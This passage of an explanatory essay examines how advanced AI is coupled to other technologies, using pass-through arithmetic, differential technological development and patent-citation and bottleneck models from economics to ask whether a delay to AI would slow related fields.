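# Which technologies arrive with advanced AI, and whether their pace can be set separately

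## What it means for two technologies to arrive together

New technologies often come in clusters, because work on one produces knowledge, tools or parts that another needs. Artificial intelligence does this on an unusual scale. Economists count it among the general-purpose technologies, which many sectors use and build further inventions on, and progress in AI can advance fields that its developers never set out to work on. AI models that write software and automated tools that break into it are one example of technologies that may arrive together. A model that can read a program well enough to repair a flaw can usually read it well enough to exploit one. If the programming models were delayed by a year, the hacking tools might be delayed by a year too, or by only six months. They might also arrive on time, because people have been writing such tools by hand for decades.

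Whether the pace of two technologies can be set separately matters to anyone who wants one without the other, or at least before it. Selective delay means holding back one technology while a related one goes ahead, and whether it can work depends on how closely the two are linked.

Developers build a general-purpose AI model in two stages. They first train it on a large, varied collection of text, computer code and images, adjusting its parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) until it predicts that material well. They then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure shifts the parameters towards whatever scored highly. Testers measure what the finished model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of scoring. Unlike a general-purpose model, a specialised model learns from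 the data of one field, such as protein structures.

### Coupling

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this relation "technology coupling" in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). In his sense, two technologies are coupled when their timing is predictably related, so that developing one will very probably lead to the other. This can happen because the first is a necessary step toward the second, or because the second is such an obvious use of the first that somebody is bound to try it.

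Bostrom's example is a plan that backfires. Suppose a funder believes that the safest route to machine intelligence is whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working copy of it on a computer. This requires models of the brain's small parts, such as the different types of neuron, but not an understanding of how thinking works. So the funder pays for brain research. The research also produces anatomical data and better models of brain circuits, and long before anyone can copy a whole brain, other engineers could use those models to build "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates some of the brain's organisation without reproducing any particular brain. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, likewise says that trying to build an emulation may lead to neuromorphic AI instead. Bostrom thought there was reason to believe that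 this would be worse than AI designed from scratch. If so, the funder aimed for the best of the three outcomes and got the worst, and would have done better to aim for AI designed from scratch.

The strongest AI systems instead came from training on text and code, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Bostrom himself called the strength of this coupling debatable. Under the definition, two technologies either have a predictable relation in timing or they don't, which is a weakness because the disputed cases are mostly matters of degree.

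### Pass-through

A number helps here. Pass-through is the share of a delay or speed-up in one technology that shows up in the timing of another:

pass-through from A to B = months by which B slips ÷ months by which A slips

If technology A comes 12 months late, and technology B comes 9 months late as a result, the pass-through is 0.75. At 1, B is delayed as long as A, and at 0 the delay to A makes no difference to B. The pass-through can also be negative. If A and B do the same job, a delay to A may lead people to put more money and talent into B, which then arrives early.

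Pass-through depends on how AI connects to the other technology. In the hacking case, a single model has both skills, so a developer who finishes the model a year late delivers both a year late. Pass-through is therefore close to 1, unless somebody removes one skill from the model or people get the same capability another way.

AI can also speed up research in another field without being part of the technology that results. Suppose a new therapy needs eight years of work at today's pace, and an AI system that doubles the pace arrives after two years. The remaining six years of work then take three, so the therapy arrives after five years. If the AI arrives one year later, the remaining five years of work take two and a half, so the therapy arrives after five and a half years, half a year later.

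In general, if AI multiplies the pace of research by *k* and arrives before the work is finished, the pass-through is 1 − 1/*k*. It is 0.5 if AI doubles the pace and 0.9 if AI multiplies it by ten. But *k* must measure the speedup of the whole project. Suppose design takes up a fifth of the researchers' time and laboratory work the rest, in alternating rounds, and AI makes the design ten times faster while the laboratory work continues at its old pace. The whole project is then only about 1.22 times faster, and the pass-through is 0.18. The laboratory work is a bottleneck, a slow input that limits output however much the others improve.

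The remaining possibility is that AI is one component of a product that also needs others. A household robot needs a model to control it and hands that are cheap and durable. If the model will be ready in 24 months and the hands in 33, the robot arrives in month 33, and the model has nine months of slack. Delaying the model by six months doesn't delay the robot. A 12-month delay to the model delays the robot by three months, a pass-through of 0.25, and a 24-month delay delays it by 15, a pass-through of 0.63. A pair of technologies therefore doesn't always have a single pass-through, because slack can absorb all of a short delay but only part of a long one.

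People can sometimes see this kind of dependence far in advance. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on steering the order of inventions, recalls that Emanuel Swedenborg noted in 1714 that heavier-than-air flying machines would need motors with enough force for their weight. Sandberg also points out that a computer needs switching components, but that these can be relays, vacuum tubes or transistors. Delaying a component affects the product much less when a replacement is readily available.

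Pass-through also depends on which technology is delayed. In the therapy example, half of any delay to AI reaches the therapy. But if a regulator holds up the therapy for a year, the pass-through to AI is zero, because AI developers aren't waiting for the therapy. Slowing AI may therefore slow biology, even where slowing one part of biology doesn't affect AI. One exception is the brain research in Bostrom's example, since its results feed into AI.

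All these numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the delay, so any estimate of pass-through has to rely on indirect evidence. Without estimates of how long an advanced AI would take to develop a given technology, or what resources it would need, *k* is also a guess. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* argues that almost nobody is making these estimates.

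### Three clocks

"Arrival" can mean at least three dates: when a capability first exists anywhere, when a particular group of people can use it, and when it is in wide use. A policy can move one of these dates by years and barely affect another.

Chipmaking machines show that a technology can exist without being available to everyone. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced equipment for printing circuits onto chips, and in 2018 the United States pressed it to restrict sales to China. This delayed Chinese firms' access to machines that already existed. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, guessed that a rival might need well over a decade to replicate ASML's advantage. US export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s were much less successful at limiting access because, as Sandberg recounts, algorithms and code were too easy to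 carry across borders.

Digital audio tape stalled at the last of the three dates. The recorders existed, but the music industry feared piracy and restricted the consumer version, so ordinary buyers could not record high-fidelity sound.

AI models can go through the same stages. A company may finish a model, keep it in-house for months, open it to selected customers and only then sell it to everyone. If the company instead releases an open-weight model, meaning it publishes the parameters for anyone to download, access goes from a handful of people to the whole world in an afternoon, and the company can't take the model back. A restriction on release can therefore have a large effect on when criminals get a hacking skill without changing when that skill first exists. A claim that some policy "delayed" a technology doesn't mean much until somebody specifies which stage it delayed.

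Sandberg finds that bans restrict research and commerce more than the technologies themselves. Researchers mostly work in the open and depend on grants and reputation, and businesses avoid lawsuits, whereas criminals are already breaking the law. He also thinks slow or uneven spread can be useful because it gives people time to observe the harm and build protections, as they did with cars.

### Changing the order on purpose

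If the timing of technologies can shift, people can try to improve it, as Bostrom proposed in 2002 under the name differential technological development. As Nielsen quotes him, Bostrom thought that a feasible technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop, and that a watertight ban is especially hard if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. But he thought people can influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what sequence. He therefore recommended slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant pushing ahead with vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while holding back biological weapons.

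Bostrom's 2002 list of things to speed up included superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because he thought it could help with other dangers such as self-replicating nanomachines. By 2014 he was more guarded. He thought it might still be better to develop superintelligence before nanotechnology, but building it might also become less risky with time, as researchers learned to control it, which was a reason to go slower. Coupling complicated the matter further, because there is no point in speeding up a good technology if developing it requires developing a terrible one first, or if it would immediately lead to a terrible one.

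Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a proposal for research funders and regulators. Their model case is clean energy, where governments advanced low-emission technologies to deal with the harm done by another set of technologies. Instead of judging inventions one at a time, they look at how the technologies in a portfolio act on each other, and at what a change in relative timing would do to the risk. Their announcement of the paper, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, sorts technologies into four categories:

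- Risk-increasing technologies harm society, either insidiously or by making a catastrophe possible.
- Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful. Carbon capture on a coal plant is one, and so are the code locks that the US began fitting to nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk and leave the risky technology as it is. A vaccine does this for a dangerous virus.
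- Substitute technologies deliver similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does for fossil fuels.

The borders between these categories are a bit fuzzy. Sandberg, a co-author of the paper, classes seat belts and airbags as defence because they don't change the basic car, though a part the manufacturer installs looks a lot like a modification. More fundamentally, Nielsen doubts whether anyone can reliably tell which technologies reduce risk in the long run.

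The approach requires someone to foresee what a technology will do and be able to change its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude only that both are "sometimes viable". Foresight was easy enough with nuclear weapons, since physicists knew how much more energy a nuclear reaction releases than a chemical one. But Soviet officials failed to foresee the use of Pyotr Ufimtsev's work in the 1960s on surfaces that do not reflect radar. His superiors saw no military value in it, the censors let him publish it, and American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg expects particular trouble with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many, mixed and hard to predict.

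The approach looks more promising when the threat is specific. Quantum computers, once they are powerful enough, will break nearly all the encryption in common use, so cryptographers are racing to put resistant methods in place first. Sandbrink and colleagues argue that the approach can still help after some harmful technologies have spread widely, which makes sense if what matters is when a technology comes into wide use. Their claims for it have become somewhat more modest. In 2022 they called it a "principle", but their December 2023 revision called it "one lens" for generating options, to be used alongside broader governance.

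### Whether it all arrives anyway

These proposals reflect an old disagreement about how much choice anyone has. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) introduced the technological completion conjecture: as long as scientific and technological effort does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. This can't be literally true of every conceivable machine, because the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, and a civilisation with finite resources will never build most of them. Sandberg raises this objection himself but dismisses it as uninteresting, because he thinks what matters is whether a civilisation could get a significant capability if somebody in it wanted to.

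Simultaneous invention is the classic evidence that technologies are inevitable. In *Progression of the Inevitable*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly notes that Elisha Gray was working on a telephone at the same time as Alexander Graham Bell, that at least three other people had made working models years before, and that Antonio Meucci had patented one in 1860. Kelly argues that once the supporting technologies exist, the next step will follow no matter who takes it. The case is good evidence that removing one inventor would hardly have delayed the telephone, but weaker evidence that nothing would have. Meucci was poor, spoke little English and could not renew his patent in 1874, so a working telephone existed for more than a decade without coming into wide use.

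The chance of a harmful release also rises with the number of actors who could make it, a problem Sandberg calls the unilateralist curse. Suppose 20 independent laboratories could each release something harmful, all of them mean well, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 100 laboratories it is above 99%. The same arithmetic favours protective technologies, because one funder who recognises their value is enough to get one started.

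The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that "complete technological determinism" leaves no room for agency. He concedes that humanity is not a very coordinated agent at present, but says it could become one, and that a civilisation that acted on purpose could choose among possible technologies. Sandberg accepts much of the conjecture but still calls technology "fundamentally choosable", because parts can be combined in so many ways that somebody always has to decide what to try next. Many inventions have also waited a long time for a backer. Charles Babbage designed a programmable mechanical calculator in the nineteenth century, and the workshops of his day could probably have made the parts, but engineers built most of it only in 1991. Sandberg also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could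 have prevented the huge epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

Much of this disagreement is about time spans. The conjecture covers the whole future of a civilisation, so it is compatible with a delay of ten years or two hundred. Bostrom answered those who think steering is futile by arguing that even if every technology eventually arrives, it still matters when it arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. Kelly also takes a middle position in *The Technium*, comparing technology to a person whose genes determine part of their development and whose choices determine the rest.

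Deciding between the two camps requires evidence on how long people have managed to hold back technologies that were wanted and feasible. Lists of simultaneous inventions are a poor guide to this because they contain only things that somebody did invent. The governance researcher Matthijs Maas has been collecting cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned after developing them. His preliminary list had about 160 candidates, though he warned that many needed much more analysis.

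## How economists measure and model links between technologies

Case histories of restraint, like those Maas is collecting, can show how long people held back a particular technology. They are less useful for estimating how strongly a change in one field generally affects another, because each case has its own politics and inventors. Economists have studied that question with larger data sets, mostly of patents, and with models of how inputs combine. The patent studies identify cases where progress in one field contributes to progress in another. The models are more useful where progress in one field achieves little because something else is scarce.

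### Complements and general-purpose technologies

Two inputs are complements if having more of one raises the return to the other. Suppose an AI developer can improve its model, and an engineering firm can rebuild its design software around AI. The better model alone would create $30 million of value, the rebuilt software alone $10 million, and the two together $70 million. Rebuilding the software is therefore worth $10 million with the old model and $40 million with the new one. Improving the model is worth $30 million if the firm keeps its old software and $60 million if it rebuilds it.

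In symbols, let V(z, T) be the value created when the model has quality z and the firm's own technology has quality T. The two are complements if

∂²V/∂z∂T > 0

which means that the gain from a small increase in T gets bigger as z increases. The order of the two derivatives makes no difference, so the relation is symmetrical. In the example, each side's progress adds the same $30 million to the value of the other's.

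Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg built a theory of growth on this condition in *General purpose technologies* (1995). In their model, one sector produces a general-purpose technology, such as semiconductors, and many other sectors use it. The producer chooses how good to make the technology, and each user chooses how much to spend on research to improve its own products. A better general-purpose technology makes the users' research more profitable, so they do more of it. Their better products enlarge the market for the general-purpose technology, which gives the producer a reason to improve it again.

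The same two-way incentive can also leave each side waiting for the other. Suppose the better model costs $40 million to develop and the rebuilt software costs $20 million. Either project alone loses $10 million, but together they cost $60 million and return $70 million. The companies could split the $70 million so that both profit, but only if each trusts the other to invest. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also found that when one user invests, the producer responds with a better technology that helps all the other users, and nobody pays the investing firm for that benefit. So in their model, both the producer and the users innovate too little.

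This slightly complicates the earlier claim that delaying a therapy has no effect on AI. If customers have fewer uses for AI, developers earn less from improving it. The effect is surely negligible for a single therapy, but a rule that delayed most commercial uses of AI would probably slow AI as well.

To qualify as a general-purpose technology in this sense, AI has to be useful in many sectors, keep improving, and make its users more inventive. The economist Charles Jones (2026) groups it with electricity, semiconductors and the internet in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Improvement is the easiest of the three to document, and Jones notes that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, beat every human on the company's two-hour coding exam. On inventiveness, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, point to AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein structures,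 and to general models that assist researchers.

The breadth of the economic effect is much less certain. Jones and Tonetti cite two forecasts from 2024 of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over a decade. Daron Acemoglu estimated less than 0.1 percentage points, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7. A more than sevenfold gap between forecasts made with similar methods suggests that neither is reliable.

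Weak productivity figures wouldn't disprove the theory of general-purpose technologies. In the model of *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, each new generation of such a technology leads people to invest in complementary inputs, and the economy benefits only once enough of these exist. Output and productivity grow slowly or even fall at first, and faster growth comes later. The history of electrification may fit this pattern, and perhaps that of computers. The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test early on, because a technology that will never transform the economy can look the same in the productivity statistics for years as one that hasn't done so yet. Patents show more directly whether one field is helping another to invent.

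### Following the citations

A patent lists earlier patents that it builds on. If patents on X-ray equipment often cite patents on electrical measurement, economists infer that knowledge flowed from electrical measurement, the "upstream" field, to X-ray equipment, the "downstream" one. *Innovation Network* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr, 2016) used 1.8 million US patents to test whether these flows predict later invention.

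They began by sorting the patents into the patent office's 36 broad fields and, in a separate analysis, into 353 narrower classes. From the citations to patents of 1975–1994 they worked out how often each field cites every other one, and how long the citations take to appear. They then multiplied these old citation rates by the number of new patents in each upstream field. This gave an expected number of patents for the downstream field:

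P̂(j, t) = Σ F(j, k, a) × P(k, t − a), summed over all other fields k and over a = 1 to 10 years

P(k, t − a) is the number of patents in upstream field k, *a* years before year t. F(j, k, a) is the rate at which field j cites patents from field k when they are *a* years old. A patent from 1990 therefore counts towards the 1997 total according to how many citations similar patents attracted in the past when they were seven years old. Acemoglu and colleagues left out citations within a field in their main analysis, because a successful field can stay successful for many reasons.

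The last step was to compare the expected and actual numbers for 1995–2004:

ln P(j, t) = b ln P̂(j, t) + φⱼ + ηₜ + ε(j, t)

The term φⱼ accounts for the usual size of each field, ηₜ accounts for good and bad years for patenting in general, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient b is the percentage by which actual patenting rises when expected patenting rises by 1%. For the broad fields, the estimate of b is 0.85, with a standard error of 0.17. The relationship is much weaker for the narrower classes, where 10% more expected patenting is associated with only 3–4% more actual patenting.

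One example compares coatings with nuclear and X-ray technology, which had similar patenting rates in 1975–1984. Nuclear and X-ray patents drew about a quarter of their outside knowledge from electrical measurement, and coatings patents drew a similar share from a miscellaneous group of chemical patents. Over the next decade, the chemical group grew much faster than electrical measurement, and after 1995 coatings grew at twice the rate of nuclear and X-ray technology.

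The effect is fairly local. Acemoglu and colleagues found a solid connection between a patent class and its ten most important upstream classes, but it faded beyond those. The top 20 upstream classes accounted for 80% of citations. *Innovation network* (Kerr, 2016), a summary of the same research, concludes that advances can matter a lot to nearby disciplines but rarely to very distant ones. Nearby disciplines can still be in different industries. Nearly half of the citations to the top ten classes crossed between the patent office's six main categories.

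Pichler, Lafond and Farmer (2020), in *Technological interdependencies predict innovation dynamics*, tried to predict how fast the number of patents in a field would grow. This is harder than predicting the number itself, which changes so slowly that last year's number is already a good guess for this year's. Their data covered 9.83 million US patents from 1836 to 2017 in about 650 fields, with citation networks for every year from 1947.

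In their model, new knowledge in a field comes from research effort and from the knowledge that already exists in the fields it cites. In the long run this gives

gᵢ = αλᵢ ÷ (1 − βWᵢᵢ) + [β ÷ (1 − βWᵢᵢ)] × Σ Wᵢⱼgⱼ, summed over all other fields j

Here gᵢ is the growth rate of field i, λᵢ is the growth rate of its research effort, α is how strongly that effort affects results, and β is how strongly existing knowledge affects them. Wᵢⱼ is the share of field i's citations that go to field j, and Wᵢᵢ is the share that go to field i itself. So a field grows partly because its research effort grows and partly because the fields it cites are growing, each weighted by its share of the citations. Pichler and colleagues estimated β at 0.85 for one-year growth and 0.94 for ten-year growth.

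In the model's illustration, two technologies each take half their knowledge from the other, so α and β are both 0.5. If research effort grows at 2% a year in one and 5% in the other, the technologies grow at 2.75% and 4.25% a year. If effort in the slower one grew at 4% instead, then by the model's equation that technology would speed up by 1.5 percentage points, to 4.25%. The other would speed up by half a point, a quarter of the total gain, without any extra research effort.

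As a check, Pichler and colleagues randomly shuffled the citation links a thousand times. The correlation between a field's growth and its neighbours' growth was close to zero in the shuffled networks but clearly positive in the real one. They then fitted the model to data up to 2002 and forecast the number of patents for each year from 2003 to 2017. For comparison, they made standard forecasts that used only each field's own history.

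With the neighbours' actual future growth rates, the network model's average error was 28 percentage points smaller than that of the standard forecasts. Without any information about the future, it was 20 points smaller. (A 20-point improvement would mean, for example, missing the true number by 60% instead of 80%.) The 20-point figure is more relevant for planning, since nobody knows next year's growth rates. The results behind that average were very uneven, with the network model doing significantly better for 41% of technologies and significantly worse for 18%.

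### From citations to months

None of this is measured in months, but with some invented numbers the equations can give a rough estimate of how much a delay in AI would slow other fields. Suppose AI patenting normally grows by 25% a year and stalls for one year. AI patents then stay 20% below the path they would have followed. Suppose also that patenting in two other fields grows by 8% a year, and that half of each field's citations are to its own earlier work. One field makes 10% of its citations to AI, and the other 2%.

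In the equation from Pichler and colleagues, the direct effect of AI on the more dependent field is 0.94 × 0.10 ÷ (1 − 0.94 × 0.5), or about 0.18. A 20% fall in AI patents lowers the field's patents by about 3.9% by the end of the decade, which is roughly six months of its normal growth. For the field with 2% instead of 10%, the loss is 0.8%, or a little over one month of growth.

The equations from Acemoglu and colleagues exclude citations within a field, so AI makes up 20% of the more dependent field's citations to other fields. A 20% fall in AI patents lowers that field's expected patents by 4% once all ten years of upstream patents reflect the drop. The effect on actual patents depends on the estimate of b.

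| Effect of a one-year stall in AI | Field with 10% of citations to AI | Field with 2% of citations to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pichler and colleagues, ten-year growth | 3.9% fewer patents, about 6 months | 0.8% fewer, about 1 month |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, broad fields | 3.4% fewer patents, about 5 months | 0.7% fewer, about 1 month |
| Acemoglu and colleagues, narrow classes | 1.4% fewer patents, about 2 months | 0.3% fewer, about 2 weeks |

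For the more dependent field, this puts the pass-through between 0.2 and 0.5. That is high for a field that makes only a tenth of its citations to AI, because AI grows so much faster than the field that a small share of the citations accounts for a large share of the growth. The calculation ignores knock-on effects through other fields, which would raise the pass-through.

Putting real citation shares into these equations would not give a reliable answer, partly because of common shocks. Cheaper chips could raise patenting in both AI and robotics even if neither field learned anything from the other, which would make a citation link between them look stronger than it is. Acemoglu and colleagues tested for this. If a general boom or customer demand explained their results, growth in the fields that cite a technology (downstream) should predict its patents about as well as growth in the fields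 it cites (upstream). They found that most of the predictive power came from the upstream fields. This weakens the common-shock explanation but doesn't rule out a shock that reaches the upstream field first and the downstream field some years later. Common shocks are an even bigger problem for the 28-point improvement that Pichler and colleagues report, because the neighbours' future growth rates already include the effect of any shock that hit the whole neighbourhood.

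Even a perfect forecast wouldn't show what happens when somebody intervenes. If a government delays AI, researchers downstream may switch to other tools or rely on work done abroad. Liu and Ma (2022), in *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation*, find that a planner who cares about long-term growth should put more research money into upstream fields, but that the case is weaker for a country that relies on foreign knowledge. Holding back upstream research would presumably also have less effect in such a country, since its downstream inventors could still read foreign results.

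Patent counts also miss much of what matters about AI. A company that keeps a training method secret, or publishes it without a patent, adds nothing to the counts. Using AI doesn't add to them either. A chemist who finds a compound with the help of an AI model will normally cite earlier compounds and not the model, so AI could greatly speed up chemistry without adding citations to AI patents. Counts also give a trivial patent the same weight as a major breakthrough. Acemoglu and colleagues describe their subject as normal innovation and leave open whether large leaps behave the same way.

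The map may also be out of date. Acemoglu and colleagues found that citation patterns were stable, with correlations above 0.8 across 20 years, but their patent data end in 2004. Pichler and colleagues fixed the list of fields in advance and warn that this ignores the emergence of breakthrough technologies. In *A new mapping of technological interdependence*, Fronzetti Colladon, Guardabascio and Venturini (2023) used the text of 6.5 million US patents from 1976 to 2021 to study what happens when links change. The effect on a field arrived relatively quickly when neighbouring fields became more inventive, but arrived late and lasted longer when the links themselves grew stronger. If AI is now forming new links with other sciences, they would be slow to show up in patents.

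### When one input holds up the rest

The patent equations have no ceiling. If AI patenting grows faster, every field that cites AI grows faster, for as long as the acceleration lasts. Real projects often run into something else that is scarce, and economists usually represent this with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. With A for the amount of AI work and B for the other input, output is

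Y = [wA^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − w)B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight w is how much AI matters at the starting point. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to the other input, users increase the ratio of AI to the other input by about σ percent. At σ = 0, users need the two inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is high, they can use either one.

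Take σ = 0.5 and equal weights. The exponent (σ − 1)/σ is then −1, and the formula becomes much friendlier:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/A + 0.5/B)

With one unit of each input, output is 1. With ten times as much AI, output is 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82, an increase of 82%. With unlimited AI, the first term falls to zero and output is 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, which is only another 10% higher.

The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier case of design and laboratory work, where weights of 0.2 and 0.8 give the overall speedup of 1.22.

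When AI becomes ten times more plentiful, the return to one more unit of B rises from 0.5 to 1.65, while the return to one more unit of AI falls from 0.5 to 0.02. Complementarity therefore makes the bottleneck, B, valuable, which gives people a strong reason to find more of it or a way to do without it.

But complementarity alone doesn't create a ceiling. Everything depends on σ:

| Elasticity σ (equal weights) | Output with 10 times more AI | Output with unlimited AI |
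|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.55 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | unlimited |
| 2 | 4.33 | unlimited |

At σ = 1, more AI raises the return to the other input, so the two are complements in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's sense, but increasing AI alone can still raise output without limit. Economists also use "complements" more narrowly, for inputs with σ below 1, which causes some confusion. Only in this narrower case does the other input become a bottleneck.

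### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti apply this model to the whole US economy. They treat production as a long series of tasks that either people or machines can do. They set the elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1, which makes every task essential and means the scarcest one limits total output. They call such tasks "weak links". For example, a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, however good its other parts were.

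They then ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some of the tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy, output is multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy. At an elasticity of 0.5, infinite software would make the country about 2% richer. Jones and Tonetti also estimate that work a person could do remotely with a computer makes up a third of the economy. In the March 2026 version of their paper, infinite productivity at all of that work raises output by just under a fifth, at an elasticity of 0.3.

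In Jones and Tonetti's January version, two months earlier, the gain was 50%. That version used an elasticity (σ) of 0.5, and little else in the calculation was different. With σ at 0.75, output would more than triple. The qualitative point still holds, because the gain is finite at any σ below 1. But the size of the gain depends so heavily on σ that the headline figures are only as reliable as the estimate of σ.

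That estimate comes mostly from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of this literature that argues for an average of 0.3, and recent papers that found 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7. They treat these numbers as upper bounds because firms in the studies can move tasks from people to machines, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks themselves are.

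Their other evidence is the share of national income that goes to computers. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds around 50 million times more transistors than in the 1970s. If the elasticity is below 1, we would expect an input's share to fall when it becomes extremely cheap. The rise in the 1990s needs another explanation, such as computers taking over new tasks faster than they became cheaper.

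None of these studies measures how easily AI can replace the other inputs to research in chemistry, robotics or computer security. Pass-through depends on this elasticity within each field, which could be far from the average for a whole economy, so applying the 0.3 estimated for American business to drug discovery would be a guess.

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to calculate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no new tasks, the US private business sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. By this estimate, most of the growth came from giving machines more tasks, and relatively little from improving them at the tasks they already did.

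The main weakness here is the measure of how many tasks machines had taken over at each date, which Jones and Tonetti got by asking ChatGPT. They are open about this and call the measurement "heroic". With their baseline figures, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but if ChatGPT's rate of automation was twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

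They simulate a future economy in which AI also helps to produce new ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than on the current trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. In Jones's talk in May, the 2040 growth figure for this fast scenario had risen to 13%. Jones concludes that growth could explode, but slowly. He cites self-driving cars as a precedent, noting that more than 20 years have passed since they completed a desert race in 2005.

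According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), Jones accepts that AI capabilities will keep growing very rapidly. But AI could improve tenfold while a technology that depends on it barely improves, in which case delaying AI by a year would set that technology back very little.

### Inventing a way around

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks economists and AI researchers disagree largely about how binding these bottlenecks are. The optimists' best reply is that AI will ease the shortage of the scarce input in the production function as well as add to the abundant one.

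In the simple formula, ten units of AI and one unit of B give an output of 1.82. Unlimited AI would raise that to 2, while doubling B instead would raise it to 3.33. Even modest success in loosening the bottleneck therefore raises output far more than any further improvement in what AI already does well, so people who own a lot of AI will presumably try to loosen it.

Jones and Tonetti's own model allows for this. They keep the list of tasks fixed but let people invent new procedures for carrying them out. Farmers once tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite. The soil still has to be tilled, but a shortage of manual labour no longer limits the harvest. New procedures let machines take over more of the tasks, so capital and labour are easier to substitute over time than the elasticity between tasks suggests. It is unclear whether AI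 will speed up this process beyond the rates in their simulations.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after one of Jones's talks, argues that it will. The elasticity matters so much in the model because people improve slowly and the weak links are the tasks that people do. Once machines can do those tasks too, σ no longer matters much. The author expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whatever tasks economic growth requires, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Bottlenecks would remain, but mostly of other kinds, such as energy.

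The logic is sound, and Jones and Tonetti's full-automation scenario leads to the same conclusion. The date is much less well supported. Bayesian Investor's main evidence is that AI models complete increasingly long tasks on a benchmark by the evaluation group METR. Bayesian Investor then simply asserts that the trend carries over to physical work, with robot hardware the main remaining constraint. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. METR's benchmark consists of computer tasks, so it provides little evidence about either.

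A bottleneck may also disappear suddenly. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps in which AI can take over an unbroken run, or "chain". If AI handles all but the middle step of a five-step job, a person has to take over the work, do that step and hand it back. An improvement that lets AI do the middle step also removes both handovers, so a small gain in AI quality produces a large gain in output. In the model, productivity therefore rises unevenly as AI improves. For the same reason, pass-through from AI to another technology could stay near zero for years and then jump when AI becomes able to do the last missing step.

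In the paper version of *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links slow the gains from AI but may speed up the risks, because breaking one link in a chain can do great damage. A criminal with an AI that is superhuman at software engineering could hack the financial system or a virology laboratory without waiting for the rest of the economy to catch up. This argument is persuasive for attacks on systems with many essential parts. But some harmful projects are themselves long chains of essential steps, and if AI helps with every step except one, the attacker is still stuck at that step.

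## Why the skills of general-purpose models rise together

The patent studies cover fields that each have their own researchers and tools. The skills of a general-purpose AI model are more closely tied because they come in the same product. One model can fix a program, solve an equation and answer questions about viruses, and a new version is usually better at all three.

The skills of general-purpose models may rise together because improving one automatically improves the others, or because developers work on each skill separately and release the results together. In both cases, delaying the whole model delays every skill in it. The explanation matters when a developer wants to hold back a single skill. If the skills are separate, it may be enough to stop funding work on that skill, but if they all depend on one underlying ability, someone has to find a way to remove it from the model.

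### How training for one task affects others

Every training example adjusts the same set of parameters, whether it is a proof, a recipe or a chemistry lecture. Predicting much of this material also takes the same skills. The next line of a chemistry solution or a loan calculation takes algebra to predict, so parameters that handle algebra well reduce the error on both. Following a long argument and going back to fix a mistake are also useful across subjects. But because the parameters are shared, an adjustment that helps with one task may worsen performance on another.

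Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested both possibilities on Qwen3-14B-Base, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning on maths problems alone, rewarding correct answers. They trained two other copies to imitate a larger model's solutions to the same problems, one with long written reasoning and one without. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

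| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
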